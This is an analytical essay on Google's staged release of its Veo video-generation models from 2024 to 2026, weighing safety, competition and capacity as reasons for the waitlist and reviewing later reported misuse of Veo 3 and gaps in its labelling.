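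Google gave a clearer explanation seven months later, when it announced Veo 2. In *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3*, van den Oord and Roman (2024) wrote that Google had been "intentionally measured" in widening access so that it could understand and improve the model's quality and safety along the way. The Decoder also described the Veo 2 rollout as cautious.

Keeping the number of users small limits harm even if the filters are poor. Learning from a small preview is harder, because serious misuse may be rare. If a share p of users would make a certain kind of harmful video, the chance that at least one of n preview users does so is

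1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, hypothetically, 1 user in 10,000 would make such a video and Google admitted 1,000 people, the chance of even one case during the preview would be about 9.5%. With a million users, Google should expect about 100 cases. Google could therefore see no incidents during a preview and still learn almost nothing about what would happen in a full release.

Veo's testers were also probably less likely than the general public to misuse it. They were mostly creators, who had little reason to fake footage of a riot and would not want to lose their access. They could tell Google whether the camera moved properly, but to find out what a propagandist could do with Veo, Google needs red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful material.

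### Other explanations for the waitlist

TechCrunch linked the waitlist to faults it had seen in Veo's clips, such as vanishing objects. This explanation fits Google's later remark about improving quality as well as safety, but any company might use a waitlist for an unfinished product.

Voicebot's *Google Debuts Veo Generative AI Video Creator* was more skeptical, saying that such a limited release looked more like an attempt to declare Veo a rival to Sora. This is plausible because Sora was still closed to the public, so Google could present Veo as a competitor without having a product ready for everyone.

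Competition may have affected later steps too. Google offered Veo to some cloud customers on 3 December 2024, and ETCentric's *Veo 2 Is Unveiled Weeks After Google Debuted Veo in Preview* described this as an attempt to get ahead of OpenAI, as word leaked that Sora's public release was near. If so, safety was not the only influence on the timing, although Google may have finished its checks by then.

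Computing capacity is another possible reason for the waitlist. The evidence is from December 2024 and mostly concerns Veo 2. A Google spokesperson told Digital Trends that Veo 2 would come to Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers, once the company could scale it sufficiently. VideoFX also limited Veo 2 to eight-second clips at 720p, although Google said the model could make clips minutes long at up to 4K. A two-minute clip at 4,096 by 2,160 pixels has 144 times as many pixels as an eight-second clip at 720p with the same frame rate, so the limit must have saved a lot of computation. It did much less for safety, since eight seconds is long enough for convincing false news footage.

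Crouse (2024) wrote in *Google Introduces Veo and Imagen 3 to AI Platform* that processing power had "caught up" that year and made video generation more practical. This remark about the whole industry suggests that capacity had been a constraint in the spring, but it does not show that Google kept the first Veo's waitlist short for that reason.

Google could have had all of these motives at once. But if safety had been the main one, Google could have said what it needed to learn before admitting more people, and it published no such conditions.

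### What outsiders could judge in 2024

Ars Technica, in a report that OODA Loop (2024) excerpted, advised readers to be very skeptical of Google's claims because it had not tried Veo and the demonstration videos were "cherry-picked". It also noted that the samples did not show humans in detail, and that earlier video models had often deformed them.

The lack of people in the samples matters for safety as well as quality. Faking a riot or a confession requires believable humans, and the samples gave little evidence of whether Veo could produce them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the waitlist was restricting access to a dangerous tool or to one still too weak to deceive many people.

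PetaPixel raised a different problem, writing that Google had not addressed whose art it used to train its models, or whether those artists knew or were paid. A waitlist cannot help with this, because testers get access only after the model has been trained.

Safety researchers, artists' groups and policy organizations seem to have said little about the preview in 2024. Most of the published reaction came from technology reporters, who wrote mainly about picture quality and Google's competition with OpenAI. They raised reasonable doubts about the samples but did not provide an expert assessment of safety. In a December interview with TechTarget, the industry analyst Kirkpatrick came closer to the subject by saying that Google's reputation for responsible AI imaging was not as strong as Adobe's, though this comment was about Google's standing with customers rather than how it released Veo.

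### How access widened

Google announced the first large expansion on 18 September 2024. Collins (2024) wrote in *Empowering YouTube creators with generative AI* that Veo would come to Dream Screen, a YouTube feature that makes backgrounds for Shorts, the site's short videos. A user would type a prompt and choose one of four images from Imagen 3, and Veo would turn that image into a six-second background. Google promised a SynthID watermark and a visible label telling viewers that AI had made the video. Van den Oord and Roman reported that YouTube creators were using the feature by mid-December.

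This was a cautious way to give many people access to Veo. Users got a short background rather than a complete scene, and they posted it on a site that Google controls and can remove videos from.

The cloud preview of 3 December was less restrictive than the name "private preview" suggests. Companies had to ask their Google representative for access (Barkley, 2024, *Veo and Imagen 3*), but one customer was Quora, whose service Poe gives the public access to many AI models. In the same announcement, a Quora manager said that, with Veo, Poe was enabling "millions of users" to generate video. That may have been partly marketing, but a company with access could still pass it on to people Google had not picked.

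Veo 2 followed on 16 December, first in VideoFX, where Google admitted more users but kept the waitlist. On 13 February 2025, nine months after the first announcement, Google opened Veo 2 in Dream Screen to anyone in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (*Veo 2 is coming to Dream Screen on YouTube Shorts*, 2025). Dream Screen users there could now make standalone clips as well as backgrounds. In April, Google began giving Veo 2 to paying Gemini app users around the world, and said in *Generate videos in Gemini and Whisk with Veo 2* that it had done extensive red teaming. Google Cloud lists 27 May 2025 as the date Veo 2 became generally available to its customers.

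By then Google had launched a stronger model, Veo 3. Announced on 20 May 2025, it could generate speech and other sound along with the picture. Collins (2025) wrote in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* that business customers and US subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use it that day. The plan cost $249 a month, according to Axios' *Google's new AI video tool floods internet with real-looking clips*. A high price limits the number of users but does not screen out people with bad intentions.

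Google put its first, faulty Veo model behind a waitlist but sold the much more convincing Veo 3 to subscribers from the first day. Veo 3 was the riskier model, so this counts somewhat against safety as the main reason for the 2024 waitlist. Google could answer that it had learned a lot in between and that it tested its later models more thoroughly. The second point is hard to check because Google published no comparable record for the first Veo.

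In 2026 Google gave its next video model to even more people at launch but held back one feature, the editing of speech in videos. It released Gemini Omni Flash in May to subscribers worldwide, and free of charge on YouTube Shorts. Google said in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it was still testing speech editing and working out how to offer it responsibly. Users could make videos with a digital copy of themselves, but The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) reported that they first had to record themselves reading out a series of numbers. That should make it harder to copy someone else from an old recording.

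This is a better example of staged release for safety than the Veo waitlist. Google named the feature it was withholding, and the danger is clear because someone could use speech editing to make a real person appear to say something they never said.

Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends that developers use Gemini Omni Flash by default and Veo 3.1 for particular uses, such as extending a scene, controlling the last frame or working with older systems. The newest version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November 2026. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that it makes clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that access through the Gemini app initially requires an Ultra subscription, but that free users can try some of its abilities in two other Google products.

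### What happened after Veo 3

Veo 3's clips soon spread widely online. Axios reported that most online viewers seemed unable to tell them from the work of human filmmakers and actors, and that the clips mostly lacked the usual signs of AI.

In June 2025, TIME magazine reported that its journalists had used Veo 3 to make convincing false videos of riots and election fraud. One showed a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, and another showed an election worker shredding ballots. After TIME contacted Google, the company said that it had clear policies on the use of its AI tools and that it would add a visible watermark to Veo 3's videos. TIME found the mark small and easy to crop out.

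TIME's test shows that Veo 3's filters allowed realistic false videos that could provoke violence or undermine an election. The journalists made these videos themselves, so the test does not show how often other people did the same or whether anyone was deceived.

In July 2025, Media Matters, a left-leaning American media watchdog, published *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*. The report described videos already circulating on TikTok, which used monkeys to represent Black people, mocked Asian and Jewish people, or joked about police shootings and concentration camps. The most popular of those it described had 14.2 million views. The report includes no reply from Google.

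Media Matters said that people had "seemingly" made the videos with Veo 3. None of the clips ran longer than eight seconds, Veo 3's limit, and they also had a "Veo" label in the corner, captions or usernames that mentioned Veo or AI, or visible signs of AI generation. The label is fairly good evidence, but any videos identified only by their length and signs such as garbled text could have come from another company's model.

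These videos expose a weakness that watermarks do not address. Media Matters pointed out that hateful material does not have to look real to reinforce racist beliefs. Viewers who knew that AI had made a video could still enjoy and share its message. The videos are also hard to filter, because monkeys running around a restaurant are harmless in a children's cartoon. A filter would have to detect what the monkeys stood for, and the user may have added the caption that made it obvious only after generating the clip.

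That explanation does not cover the case in 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*. The channel started on 20 June 2025 and posted 27 videos, which carried a visible Veo watermark and together had more than 175,000 views. The videos showed women being shot in the head, which is plainly violent content that Google's filters are meant to block. YouTube, which Google owns, removed the channel after 404 Media asked about it.

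Labeling on YouTube has also been unreliable. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found in April 2026 that YouTube had failed to label half of the Veo videos in the test. Google's September 2024 promise covered videos made in Dream Screen, so this result does not prove that Google broke it. But Google could have used its own watermark to recognize Veo videos made elsewhere.

None of these cases shows that the 2024 preview failed. They involved Veo 3, a later model that could generate speech and far more realistic video and was available to many more people. With equally good filters and the same rate of misuse, 1,000 times as many users would make 1,000 times as many harmful videos. Veo 3 could therefore have let more harmful videos through even if its filters were better than the first Veo's.

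The cases are more relevant to Google's argument that a slow release would let it improve safety before more people gained access. Google had tested Veo 2 for hate speech, violence and misinformation, so it knew about these dangers well before it launched Veo 3. It either missed the weaknesses that journalists and TikTok users found within weeks, or released the model without fully fixing them. A few dozen bad videos could be a tiny fraction of Veo 3's output, but Google has not published the failure rates that would show whether they are.

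No harmful use of a clip from the 2024 VideoFX preview seems to have become public. That would be expected if the waitlist worked, but with so few users there may have been no misuse to find, and until December 2025 the public had no tool for checking whether a suspicious video came from Veo.
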